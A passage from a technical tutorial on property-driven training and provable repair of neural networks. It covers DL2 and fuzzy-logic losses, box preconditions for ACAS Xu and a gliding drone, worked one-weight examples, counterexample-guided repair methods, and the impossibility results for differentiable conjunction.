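The two terms have different scales, since pixels run from 0 to 1 while raw scores can differ by many units. Moving z a further 0.05 outside the ball adds only 0.05 to the first term but may lower the second by much more. Gradient methods then tend to reduce one term greedily and neglect the other.

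DL2 therefore picks out the conditions in the formula that confine z to a convex set that is fast to project onto. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Fischer and colleagues list line segments and balls under three measures of distance as suitable sets. DL2 removes these conditions from the formula, enforces them by projection, and searches for z using the loss of the remaining formula.

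Leaving out parts of a property can remove most of the terms in the loss. One DL2 query asks for a 32 × 32 colour image that a network classifies as a truck and that differs from a given picture of a deer by more than 5 but less than 25 in its most changed pixel value. Every value must also lie between 0 and 255, which adds 6,144 comparisons. DL2 passes these bounds directly to the optimiser, leaving only 11 terms in the loss. The requirement to differ by more than 5 stays in the loss because it cuts a hole in the middle of the region of allowed images, so that region is not convex.

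The separation in DL2's published training procedure is incomplete, because it searches with the reduced formula but updates the weights with the loss of the whole formula. For a property written as an implication, this would bring back the factor ε − d. Fischer and colleagues avoid the factor in their robustness experiments by writing the region into the quantifier, as "for all z in the ball, S(z)".

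### Boxes, and a drone modelled on a seed

A ball suits images but not every kind of input. Flinkow and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the ball around a sentence's numerical encoding may contain no other valid sentence. A controller's inputs are physical quantities with different units, and engineers usually know a range for each. The paper's framework therefore turns P into a hyper-rectangle, a box with a lower bound l_i and an upper bound u_i for each input x_i.

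The translation follows the structure of P. A condition l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i restricts one input and leaves the others at default bounds, which usually come from the data. "And" becomes the intersection of two regions, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes the complement of a region. For images, intersecting the ε-ball with the box of valid pixel values stops the search from producing invalid images.

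*Property-driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, 2025) formalises the ACAS Xu rule that the network must advise "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The precondition limits the distance to 250 to 400 feet, the angle to 0.2 to 0.4 radians, the heading to within 0.005 radians above −π, and each speed to a set range. Only the requirement that "strong right" has the lowest score goes into the loss.

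The main example in the 2025 framework paper is the gliding drone mentioned earlier. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) models the drone on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which glides long distances. The drone should follow the line y = −x, descending one metre for every metre it travels forward. Kessler and colleagues recorded 24 decisions by a conventional controller in each of nine simulated flights, and trained networks to imitate the controller.

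Flinkow and colleagues train for four properties:

- If the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, which pitches it down.
- If it is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19.
- If it is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the output is at most 0.187, which pitches it up.
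- If it is within 2 metres of the line, the output differs from the output at a nearby sample by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs.

For the second property and a sample with a horizontal position of 10 metres, the definitions give this box:

| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local x-velocity (m/s) | 0.97 | 3.49 | default |
| Local y-velocity (m/s) | −0.61 | −0.04 | default |
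| Rate of pitching | −0.36 | 0.05 | default |
| Pitch angle (rad) | −0.786 | −0.747 | property |
| Horizontal position x (m) | 0.48 | 41.71 | default |
| Vertical position y (m) | −12 | −8 | property |

DL2's loss for the postcondition is max(0.184 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) − 0.19, 0). An output of 0.192 has a loss of 0.002, no matter which point in the box produces it.

### When the box is larger than the precondition

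The box in the table does not match the phrase "close to the line". Whether a drone is close depends on x and y together, but a box needs constant bounds for each. Flinkow and colleagues therefore calculate the bounds on y from the sample's horizontal position rather than the tested point's. If x can vary over its default range, the box includes a drone at x = 40 and y = −10, which is 30 metres above the line. Only about a tenth of the box lies within 2 metres of the line.

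A network that satisfies S throughout a larger box also satisfies the original property, so enlarging the box is logically safe. But it makes training harder and can make properties conflict. With the same sample, the box for the third property also contains points at x = 40 and y = −10. Training on this box pushes the network to pitch the drone up at those points, while the first property, as its wording suggests, requires the drone to pitch down. Only an output of exactly 0.187 satisfies both.

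Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that the original conditions describe half-spaces, which no box can represent, and cite earlier work that considers tighter shapes too computationally demanding to construct. For this drone, a simpler remedy is to search over x and the height above the line, h = x + y. The condition becomes the constant bound −2 ≤ h ≤ 2, and the program can recover y as h − x.

The mismatch also affects verification. According to Kessler and colleagues, Marabou can handle conditions that relate one input to another, but not every verifier can. An engineer could therefore train with the box as the precondition and verify with the exact region.

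Small errors in the bounds have similar effects, and the framework paper contains two. One ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder flying at no more than 60 feet per second, but the printed encoding gives 60 as a lower bound and so selects the faster intruders. For the drone, "moving fast" is encoded as a local x-velocity of at most −0.3, although that velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49. The resulting box is empty, which would make the third property trivially true. The paper reports test points for this property, so the program presumably used a different bound. A threshold of −0.3 would fit the local y-velocity.

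### Disjunctions, equalities and preconditions about the network

"Or" in a precondition usually produces a region that is not a box. If an intruder may be at an angle of −0.4 to −0.2 or of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, the smallest box around both ranges also includes intruders straight ahead. The program of Flinkow and colleagues stores one lower and one upper bound per input, so it cannot represent two separate ranges. However, "(A or B) implies S" is equivalent to "A implies S, and B implies S", so the program can search each box separately and keep the worse result. The same method works for "not", but it can require many boxes, because the outside of a box splits into up to 12 boxes with six inputs and up to 1,568 with 784 pixels.

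An equality that is hard to train on as part of a loss can sometimes be enforced by projection instead. One of DL2's properties applies only to images z on the line segment between two training images x and x′, so that z = λx + (1 − λ)x′ for some λ between 0 and 1. A randomly chosen image will practically never satisfy this condition, P. If the whole implication goes into the loss, "not P" has a constant loss on the segment and a loss of 0 everywhere else, so a point just off the segment gives no training signal. Projection puts z exactly on the segment. The program could also search over λ, a single number, and calculate z from it.

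The reduction fails when the precondition mentions the network's output. Changing θ then changes which inputs satisfy the precondition, and the right correction may be to make it false. If only part of the precondition mentions the output, the formula can be rearranged. "P(x) and R(f(x)) together imply S(f(x))" is equivalent to "P(x) implies (not R(f(x)) or S(f(x)))", so P still defines the region and R moves into the loss.

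van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, measured how much the precondition matters in such cases. They trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images and used logical rules on the rest. One rule was that if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y show the same digit. Both sides of each rule depend on the outputs of trained networks. Without the rules, the accuracy was 95.0%.

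| Implication | Accuracy | Share of the gradient on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0% | 50% |
| Product, 1 − p(1 − q) | 96.9% | 8% |
| Gödel, max(1 − p, q) | 96.1% | 10% |
| Product, q/p when p > q | 94.0% | 86% |
| Gödel, q when p > q | 90.6% | 100% |

The implications in the first and last rows have the same derivative with respect to the conclusion, but the one in the last row has none with respect to the precondition. Without that part of the gradient, accuracy fell by more than six points, to below that of training without rules. Judging by the labels, this may be because at least 93% of each implication's push on conclusions went to false ones, while 97% of Łukasiewicz logic's push against preconditions was correct.

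If the precondition stays in the loss, training can satisfy a rule by lowering the network's confidence that the rule applies. For "all ravens are black", van Krieken and colleagues start with a confidence of p = 0.6 in "raven" and q = 0.5 in "black". Following the gradient of 1 − p(1 − q) can end with about 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". The network then classifies the object as black because of a rule about ravens, even though it gives a low probability that the object is a raven.

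## How is a network corrected around one sample?

Training programs approximate the min-max problem of the previous section one sample at a time. They also have to keep the network accurate, so they add the prediction loss and

minimise over θ the average, over all samples (v, y), of: prediction loss at v + λ × (the largest L_S(x, θ) for any x in the ε-ball around v).

The number λ sets how much the logical loss counts. For one sample v with recorded answer y, a program goes through these steps:

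1. Pick a random starting point x in the ball around v.
2. Compute the gradient of the logical loss with respect to x and move x a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If x leaves the ball, project it back.
3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times, usually from several starting points, and keep the x with the highest logical loss.
4. Add λ times the logical loss at x to the prediction loss at v.
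5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to θ, treating x as a constant, and update θ.

Steps 1 to 3 are projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to increase the logical loss. When the program returns to v, it searches again, because the update may have moved the worst point.

The search takes most of the computing time. On MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues (2025) used 20 steps from each of 30 random starts, so a program may compute 600 gradients for an image before updating the weights once. For the gliding drone, they used 50 steps from each of 80 starts. They also replaced plain PGD with the variant AutoPGD, because plain PGD's success depends heavily on settings such as step size.

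### A network with one weight

The network f(x) = wx, with w = 2, is small enough to work through by hand. The sample is v = 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The property requires |f(x) − f(1)| ≤ 0.1 for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. Since f(x) − f(1) = w(x − 1), the output changes most at the ends of this interval, by 0.1|w|. The property therefore holds exactly when −1 ≤ w ≤ 1.

At w = 2, a successful search ends at x = 1.1 (or at 0.9, which gives the same loss). The output there is 2.2 instead of 2, a change of 0.2, so the DL2 loss is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. As a function of w, this loss is 1.1w − w − 0.1 = 0.1w − 0.1, and its gradient is 0.1. With a step size of 5, the update takes w to 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. The output at x = 1.1 now changes by 0.15, so the loss is 0.05 and the gradient is still 0.1. Another update takes w to 1.0, where the loss is 0 and the property holds.

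So far the example has no prediction loss. Suppose the recorded answer at v is 2, so that the squared error is (w − 2)². This error is 0 at the start and grows as the correction proceeds. For w above 1, the total loss is

(w − 2)² + λ(0.1w − 0.1),

which is lowest at w = 2 − 0.05λ. With λ = 10, training settles at w = 1.5. The total loss is then as low as it can be, but the output still changes by 0.15 and the property is false. Training reaches w = 1 only with λ = 20 or more.

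However, a larger λ can make gradient descent oscillate. With λ = 40 and a step size of 0.1, w eventually alternates between about 1.11 and 0.89, because the logical loss pushes it down when it is above 1 and the prediction loss pulls it up when it is below 1. Whether the final network satisfies the property then depends on the step at which training stops, though a smaller step size makes the jumps smaller.

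The two losses conflict partly because the model has only one weight. Adding a constant allows f(x) = x + 1, which gives the correct answer at v and satisfies the property. Larger networks can represent more such solutions, but training them to satisfy a property usually still lowers accuracy. In the MNIST robustness test by Flinkow and colleagues (2025), training with DL2 raised the share of images that withstood PGD from 0.49% to 92.38% but lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. With a fuzzy logic, the share rose to 93.04% and accuracy fell to 87.48%. For the drone that should steer moderately when close to its path, DL2 raised the corresponding share from 0% to 95.31%, but the typical steering error nearly tripled.

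### Choosing λ

Papers write the weighting differently. The form used here follows Flinkow and colleagues (2026). Their 2025 paper multiplies the prediction loss by λ and the logical loss by 1 − λ, so the example's λ = 20 would be about 0.048 in that form. The sample code in Vehicle's tutorial gives each loss a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to λ = 1 here and would leave w at 1.95.

A suitable λ depends on the scale of both losses. In the example, it has to be as large as 20 because the ball's small radius gives the logical loss a gradient of only 0.1. The 2025 paper adjusts the loss weights during training with GradNorm, an existing algorithm that compares the sizes of the gradients. The 2026 paper sets λ in proportion to the size of the prediction loss's gradient divided by the size of the logical loss's gradient.

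Balancing the gradients in this way does not ensure that the property will hold after training. In the one-weight example, the two gradients point in opposite directions whenever w is between 1 and 2. If λ is the ratio of their sizes, they cancel and w stops changing. At w = 1.5, for instance, the sizes are 1 and 0.1, so the rule gives λ = 10, and with that value training settled while the property was still false. In a network with thousands of weights, the two gradients are seldom exactly opposed, so training can usually make some progress on both losses.

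### Why not just add nearby points to the data?

Data augmentation is a simpler method. The engineer draws random points from the ball around each sample, gives them the sample's label, and trains as usual. In the example, training minimises the average of (wx − 2)² over x between 0.9 and 1.1. The result is w ≈ 1.993, which barely differs from 2 because points above v lower w almost as much as points below v raise it.

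Adversarial training uses the nearby point with the highest prediction loss instead of random ones. In this example it leaves w at 2, where the outputs at 0.9 and 1.1 both miss the answer by 0.2, because any change to w makes one of these errors larger. Both methods would do well if the model could add a constant, because it could then output 2 everywhere. But they train for correct answers near v, and a network can get closer to those answers without meeting the limit δ. The logical loss directly measures how far the network violates that limit.

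Vehicle's tutorial raises a different objection to augmentation. If the true boundary between two classes runs through a ball, some of the new points get the wrong label. Where the balls of two differently labelled samples overlap, nearly identical points can get contradictory labels. The property |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ needs no labels for the new points, so it avoids contradictory data. But it is still the wrong property if the correct answer changes inside the ball, because it limits how much the output can change there.

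### When the search misses the violation

Suppose w = 2 and the search starts at x = 1.03. The output changes by 0.06, which is within the limit, so the DL2 loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at every other point within 0.05 of v, so its gradient with respect to x is 0 and the search does not move. The gradient with respect to w is also 0, so the program leaves w unchanged, even though x = 1.1 breaks the property.

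At w = 2 this flat part covers half of the ball, and a few random starts will almost certainly include one outside it. But the flat part grows as the network improves. At w = 1.1 it covers 91% of the ball, and the chance that 30 random starts all land in it is about 6%. At w = 1.01 that chance is about 74%. The search is therefore most likely to fail when only a small violation is left, which a verifier will still reject.

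A signed loss has no such flat part because it keeps the negative values of |f(x) − f(v)| − δ instead of replacing them with 0, as STL_ν (with its sign reversed) and QLL do. At x = 1.03 the signed loss is −0.04 and rises as x moves away from v, so the search reaches 1.1. The search lacks a direction only if it starts at exactly x = v.

Where the loss is flat also depends on how a program uses DL2. Fischer and colleagues' original search minimises the loss of the negated postcondition, here "the output changes by more than 0.1". That loss has a slope at x = 1.03 and becomes flat just past x = 1.05. At that point the search has found a violation but not the worst one, so the next update of w is smaller than it would be at x = 1.1.

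Signed losses have a drawback when the program updates the weights, because they keep rewarding changes after the property holds. The table shows where training settles in the one-weight example if the search always finds the worst point.

| λ | w with the DL2 loss | w with the signed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 |

With w = 0 the network outputs 0 for every input, so it is perfectly robust but useless. An engineer using a signed loss therefore has to be more careful not to set λ too high.

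Flinkow and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of loss on a property with a single comparison: the raw score of the correct class must stay above a threshold throughout the ball. The property contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ mainly in whether the loss stops at 0. PGD found no violations in MNIST networks trained with DL2, STL_ν or QLL. However, Marabou proved the property for 93.4% of the images it checked on networks trained with either signed loss, and for only 24.2% with DL2. The authors suggest that DL2's zero gradients are part of the reason, and that the range of a signed loss matches the cross-entropy loss better. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

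### What a corrected sample leaves open

In the one-weight example, checking x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 is enough to confirm that the correction worked for the whole ball, because a linear function changes most at the ends of an interval. A network with ReLUs can have its worst point anywhere inside the ball, and lowering the loss at one point can raise it at another. A logical loss of 0 at the points tried therefore doesn't show that the loss is 0 throughout the ball.

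The correction can also worsen the network's outputs on other samples, because all samples share the same weights. Suppose that the data also contain the input 3 with the answer 6. The original w = 2 fits both samples exactly. Lowering w to 1 to correct the network at v = 1 changes the output at 3 from 6 to 3, and neither loss at v measures this error. When the program reaches the other sample, training on its prediction loss will raise w again, and the property at v may fail again.

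The correction at v concerns only inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. In this example, w = 1 limits the slope everywhere because the model has only one slope. A ReLU network can have a different slope at x = 5, where the correction may have had no effect or made the slope steeper.

### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

Neural network repair starts with a trained network that violates a property and searches for a similar network that provably satisfies it. A common approach, counterexample-guided repair, treats the property as a constraint rather than a penalty. A verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample. An optimiser then changes the parameters so that the property holds at every counterexample found so far, while minimising another measure, such as the training loss or the distance from the original parameters. These two steps repeat until the verifier proves that no counterexample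 remains.

In the one-weight example, the verifier returns x = 1.1. The optimiser then minimises (w − 2)² subject to 0.1w ≤ 0.1, which doesn't require choosing a λ, and immediately gets w = 1. The verifier confirms that the property now holds.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that whenever this loop ends, its result satisfies the property and minimises J, at least among similar parameters. They then examine whether the loop has to end:

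| Model | Input region | Counterexample used | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded, with flat sides | worst | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | worst | yes |
| Neural network | bounded | worst | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded | worst | no |
| Any, even linear regression | any | any | no |

For linear models, the proof uses the same fact as the check at 0.9 and 1.1, that the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. A region with flat sides has finitely many corners, so the verifier eventually has no new ones to find. Robustness and the ACAS Xu rules belong to the third row, where the worst point can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends in this case.

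The last row matters because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose the model is θ − x and its output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so θ must be at least 1. Suppose also that J is the size of θ, and that θ starts at 0. The worst counterexample is x = 1, and correcting it gives θ = 1 in one step. But a verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, the optimiser raises θ just enough to repair the latest counterexample, so θ never exceeds 1/2.

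Such sequences did not cause trouble in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks in 50 MNIST cases and 34 ACAS Xu cases, among others. For these larger networks, having the verifier always find the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but having it stop at the first one usually took less time overall. PGD sped up the MNIST repairs further. It was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. The program ran the verifier only when PGD found nothing more, so a failed PGD search added time but could not lead to a false guarantee.

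### Making the effect of a change exact

The optimiser's task is hard because each weight in a ReLU network affects both the slope of the network's output and the places where that slope changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate these two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy, which never changes, determines which ReLUs are on for a given input. The other computes the output with exactly those ReLUs on. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output at any fixed input is a linear function of the change. Finding the smallest sufficient change is then a linear programme, for which efficient solvers exist.

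Their example is a network with one input whose output is −x for x between 0 and 1 and −1 for x between 1 and 2. The repair should bring the output at 0.5 between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. If Δ2, Δ3 and Δ4 are changes to three of the parameters in the first layer, the new outputs are

- −0.5 − 0.5Δ2 at x = 0.5
- −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 at x = 1.5.

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 ≈ 1.13 and Δ4 = 0. It gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, so both requirements hold.

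If the linear programme has a solution, the repaired network is correct at every listed point, and no smaller change to that layer would be enough. If it has none, no change to that layer of the second copy can correct all the points. Gradient descent can't show that a repair is impossible, since a run may fail only because the settings were poor.

The guarantee covers only the listed points, and the repair can make the network worse between them. In the example, the original output was continuous at x = 1, but the repaired output jumps there from −1.6 to about −0.47. This happens because the unchanged copy still switches a ReLU on at x = 1, while the changed copy no longer gives that ReLU the value 0 there. Two inputs on either side of 1 can therefore get very different outputs however close they are, so the repaired network is not robust around that point.

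Sotoudeh and Thakur can also repair whole regions if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The unchanged copy keeps the boundaries of the linear pieces in place, so enforcing the property at the corners of each piece is enough. To keep the same network's output between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x from 0.5 to 1.5, they impose the limits at 0.5, at 1 from both sides, and at 1.5. Changing a single weight by 0.2 is enough to guarantee the limits over the whole interval.

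The number of pieces and corners limits this method. Sotoudeh and Thakur can compute the pieces quickly for one-dimensional regions, such as all the mixtures of a clear image and a foggy one, and for two-dimensional regions in medium-sized networks. The method cannot handle the ball around a 784-pixel image, which has 2^784 corners even before the network divides it into pieces.

### Changing the early layers and verifying afterwards

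A newer method again uses gradient descent to make the correction, and uses a verifier to guarantee it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and late layers, which stay fixed and turn the features into an answer. The preimage of the correct answer is the set of all features that the late layers turn into that answer.

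Computing the whole preimage is impractical, so the program, ProRepair, looks for a small box inside it. It starts with a box around the features of the faulty input and computes bounds on the late layers' outputs over that box. If the bounds don't prove that every point in the box leads to the correct answer, it moves the box in the direction that improves them and tries again. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers until the input's features are close enough to the centre of the box to be inside it, which makes the answer correct.

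To repair a region, ProRepair finds a counterexample, corrects it as a single point, and tries to verify the region. If that fails, it splits the region in two and repeats the process, up to a limit of 10,000 parts. Ma and colleagues prove that any network ProRepair returns satisfies the property over the whole region. They do not prove that it always returns one, or that the change is the smallest possible.

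ProRepair was tested on 36 ACAS Xu networks with the rule that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds for each. APRNN, a 2023 method that relies on linear programmes, repaired 8. The effect on the rest of the networks' behaviour is unknown because the ACAS Xu data are not public. The repairs may not make the aircraft safer, since this appears to be the rule whose violations Katz and colleagues found acceptable.

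Ma and colleagues also compared the methods on single points. They used each method to correct a network for MNIST digits, with six layers of 100 nodes, on 100 images with one kind of corruption, such as fog or blur. The table shows averages over 15 tests. PRDNN is Sotoudeh and Thakur's program.

| | Time | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on other corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 96.3% | 75.3% |
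| PRDNN | 5.1 s | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| APRNN | 99.8 s | 93.4% | 80.3% |
| ProRepair | 1.6 s | 95.6% | 88.1% |

Each of the three methods corrected all 100 listed images, but PRDNN improved accuracy on other images with the same corruption by only 1.4 percentage points. A guarantee at many points may therefore help little at similar ones.

The differences were larger for image classifiers with backdoors, hidden patterns that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. PRDNN took between 15 minutes and more than six hours to correct 50 images, and for some networks ran out of memory at 256 GB. In the worst case, it reduced a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 8.4%. ProRepair took about two seconds or less in nearly every case and left the same classifier with an accuracy of 96.7%.

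The computation APRNN needs for a region rises steeply with the number of pixels that may vary. With 16 pixels, it has to handle 65,536 corners. On MNIST, this took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, whereas ProRepair finished in under a second.

### Protecting other inputs

Keeping the change small makes harm to other inputs less likely but does not rule it out. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for language-processing transformers, therefore requires the inputs under repair to reach a minimum margin in favour of the correct answer, and a separate list of inputs to keep a minimum margin in favour of their original answer. WARP calculates each change using a linear approximation of the network, so it repeats the calculation after each change and finally checks the margins on the real network. The constraints and the final check do not cover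 any other inputs.

Other researchers give up the guarantee so they can repair larger networks and more kinds of fault. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to a fault, then uses an evolutionary search to adjust the neurons that seem most responsible. Accuracy typically falls by less than 2%, but tests are the only evidence that the fault is gone.

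There are also theoretical reasons to expect guaranteed repair to be computationally demanding. A repair program has to decide whether there are parameters for which a property holds for every input, whereas a verifier only has to check the property for fixed parameters. When several layers may change, the unknown weights multiply one another. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid these products by changing a single layer. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places the repair problem in a complexity class above that of verification, and in a different class if the weights can take only finitely many values. Wurm also points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round the result afterwards, which changes the problem they are solving. A proof about the unrounded network does not automatically apply to the rounded one, so an engineer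 has to verify the weights that the system will use.

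## What should a differentiable logic guarantee, and what cannot be had together?

Differentiable logics differ most in how they compute "and". Researchers have proposed several properties that this operation should have, some from ordinary logic and others from the needs of gradient-based training. The two groups conflict, so no logic has all the properties. Values below are truth values, where higher means truer, except for DL2's, which are losses.

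### What "and" should do

Let C(a, b) be the value of "A and B" when A has the value a and B has the value b. Ordinary logic suggests three requirements:

- commutativity: C(a, b) = C(b, a)
- associativity: C(C(a, b), c) = C(a, C(b, c))
- idempotence: C(a, a) = a

Commutativity and associativity let an engineer write conditions in any order and with any brackets, and let a compiler rearrange them, without changing the loss. Associativity also matters to logicians, because the algebraic structures they use to study fuzzy logics require it. Idempotence, as Affeldt and colleagues explain, stops duplicated conditions from skewing the training. It also keeps the combined value on the same scale as the individual values. Ten conditions that each have the value −0.1 together have the value −0.1 rather than −1, so the weight λ of the logical loss doesn't need retuning whenever conditions are added.

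Varnai and Dimarogonas add requirements that come from learning. One is scale-invariance, meaning that multiplying every input by the same non-negative number should multiply the result by that number. "And" then behaves the same way whether the margins are thousandths or thousands, which an engineer may not know in advance. The minimum and DL2's sum have this property, but DL2's "or" does not, because it multiplies losses. Converting metres to feet makes the loss of an "and" 3.28 times as large but the loss of a two-part "or" almost 11 times as large, so changing units can alter the relative weight of the parts of a formula.

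Another requirement is smoothness. An optimiser uses the gradient at one point to predict the effect of a step, and the prediction can fail if the gradient jumps. However, Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a conjunction C(a, b) cannot be smooth everywhere if it is idempotent and its sign shows whether it is true. When b is positive, C(a, b) has to change sign as a passes 0, so C(0, b) = 0. C therefore stays at 0 as b rises from 0, and its slope with respect to b at (0, 0) is 0. By the same argument, its slope with respect to a is 0 there too. If C were smooth, C(ε, ε) would then be much smaller than ε for small positive ε, but idempotence requires it to equal ε.

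They therefore ask only for weak smoothness, which requires C to be continuous and allows its gradient to jump only where two or more conjuncts tie for the smallest value. They state that the minimum fails even this condition, but it meets their definition. Where one conjunct is strictly the smallest, the minimum equals that conjunct at all nearby points, so its gradient is constant there.

### Shadow-lifting

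The minimum has a different weakness. If several conjuncts all have the value −1, raising one of them leaves the minimum at −1. This is a serious problem for the robot in Varnai and Dimarogonas's experiment, which learns by trying random variations and comparing their scores. When the conjuncts are tied, a variation scores better only if it improves every one of them. If each conjunct independently had a one-in-two chance of improving, this would happen once in eight tries with three conjuncts and about once in a thousand with ten. With an average instead of the minimum, about half of the variations would score better.

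Shadow-lifting excludes this behaviour. Let A_M be the "and" of M conjuncts with values ρ1, …, ρM. For every number ρ other than 0 and every position i, it requires

∂A_M(ρ1, …, ρM)/∂ρi > 0 at ρ1 = … = ρM = ρ.

So when all conjuncts have the same value, a small improvement in any one of them must improve the conjunction.

Shadow-lifting constrains "and" only at points where the conjuncts are equal, so STL_ν can have it even though improving a conjunct sometimes lowers the result, as an earlier example showed. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that for any "and" that meets all their requirements, improving a conjunct must sometimes lower the result. They also require the result to lie between the smallest and the largest conjunct.

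As ρ increases from −1, A(−1, ρ) starts at −1 and shadow-lifting makes it rise. But scale-invariance gives A(−1, ρ) = ρ × A(−1/ρ, 1) for positive ρ, so its value for large ρ depends on A(h, 1) for h near 0. If h is slightly negative, A(h, 1) lies between h and 0, so its slope there is at most 1. If h is slightly positive, A(h, 1) is at least h, so its slope is at least 1. Weak smoothness makes the two slopes equal, so both are 1. As ρ grows, A(−1, ρ) therefore falls back towards ρ × (−1/ρ) = −1.

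In STL_ν with ν = 1, the conjunction's value rises from −1 to about −0.83 when the second conjunct reaches −0.12. It then falls to −0.90 when the second conjunct is 1 and −0.98 when it is 3, so making the second conjunct true gives a worse score than leaving it slightly false.

Ślusarz and colleagues state the definition without the restriction to equal conjuncts, and their table lists STL_ν as having the property, but STL_ν has it only under the original, restricted definition. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) deliberately sets a stronger requirement. Each connective should increase strictly in every argument, whatever the arguments' values. DL2's "and" also meets this requirement, since a sum has slope 1 in each argument.

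Neither version sets a minimum size for the slope. In product logic, if 100 conjuncts each have the value 0.9, the slope for each is 0.9^99, or about 0.00003. This is positive but may be too small to help training.

### Why three of these properties exclude one another

No differentiable "and" can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Two conjuncts are enough for the proof. Let C be the two-input "and", and let p and q be its slopes with respect to the first and second inputs at (a, a).

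1. By idempotence, C(a, a) = a. Raising both inputs by a small amount h must raise the result by h, so p + q = 1.
2. By associativity and idempotence, C(a, C(a, b)) = C(C(a, a), b) = C(a, b). Differentiate both ends with respect to b and set b = a. The chain rule gives q × q = q, so q is either 0 or 1.
3. In the same way, C(C(a, b), b) = C(a, b). Differentiating with respect to a at a = b gives p × p = p, so p is either 0 or 1.
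4. Shadow-lifting makes both slopes positive, so both are 1. Their sum is then 2, which contradicts the first step.

Without shadow-lifting, one slope can be 1 and the other 0, as in C(a, b) = a, which ignores B. Commutativity also rules this out, because it makes the slopes equal, so each would have to be 1/2. An "and" that is commutative, associative and idempotent therefore cannot be differentiable where its inputs are equal. The minimum, which has all three properties, has a kink there.

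Any two of the three properties can coexist. The minimum is associative and idempotent, and addition is associative and has shadow-lifting. The ordinary average is idempotent and has shadow-lifting, but its result depends on grouping. Averaging 1 and 2 and then averaging the result with 3 gives 2.25, while averaging 2 and 3 first and then averaging the result with 1 gives 1.75.

Varnai and Dimarogonas give a shorter argument that compares two lists of three conjuncts, (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε). If "and" is associative and idempotent, the duplicates in each list merge, and both lists have the value C(1, 1 + ε). But the second list should score higher, because its middle conjunct is higher.

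That last step needs more than their definition provides, because neither list consists of equal values. Differentiability at (1, 1, 1) is enough. For small ε, the value of the second list then exceeds that of the first by about ε times the slope for the middle conjunct, which shadow-lifting makes positive. Both proofs therefore rely on differentiability and do not cover the unusual case of a function that has slopes in each separate direction at a point but is not differentiable there.

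Papers disagree on whether the result has been proved. Ślusarz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof fails in their framework, and left the claim as a conjecture. Affeldt and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, cite it as proved.

### What each logic gives up

The table combines results from Ślusarz and colleagues and Affeldt and colleagues for "and" in each logic.

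| Logic | Associative | Idempotent | Shadow-lifting | Scale-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel (minimum) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Product | yes | no | yes | no |
| STL_ν | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | no | no | no |
| Yager | yes | no | no | no |

With the minimum, gradient descent works on one conjunct at a time. This can be as fast as working on all of them through an average. Suppose that three conjuncts have the value −1, that training can adjust them separately, and that the step size is 0.1. The minimum raises one conjunct by 0.1 per step, while an average raises all three by about 0.033, so both need about 30 steps to reach 0. The minimum can cause problems when the conjuncts depend on the same weights, because a step that raises the smallest conjunct may lower the others, and the gradient does not reflect this until one of them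 becomes the smallest.

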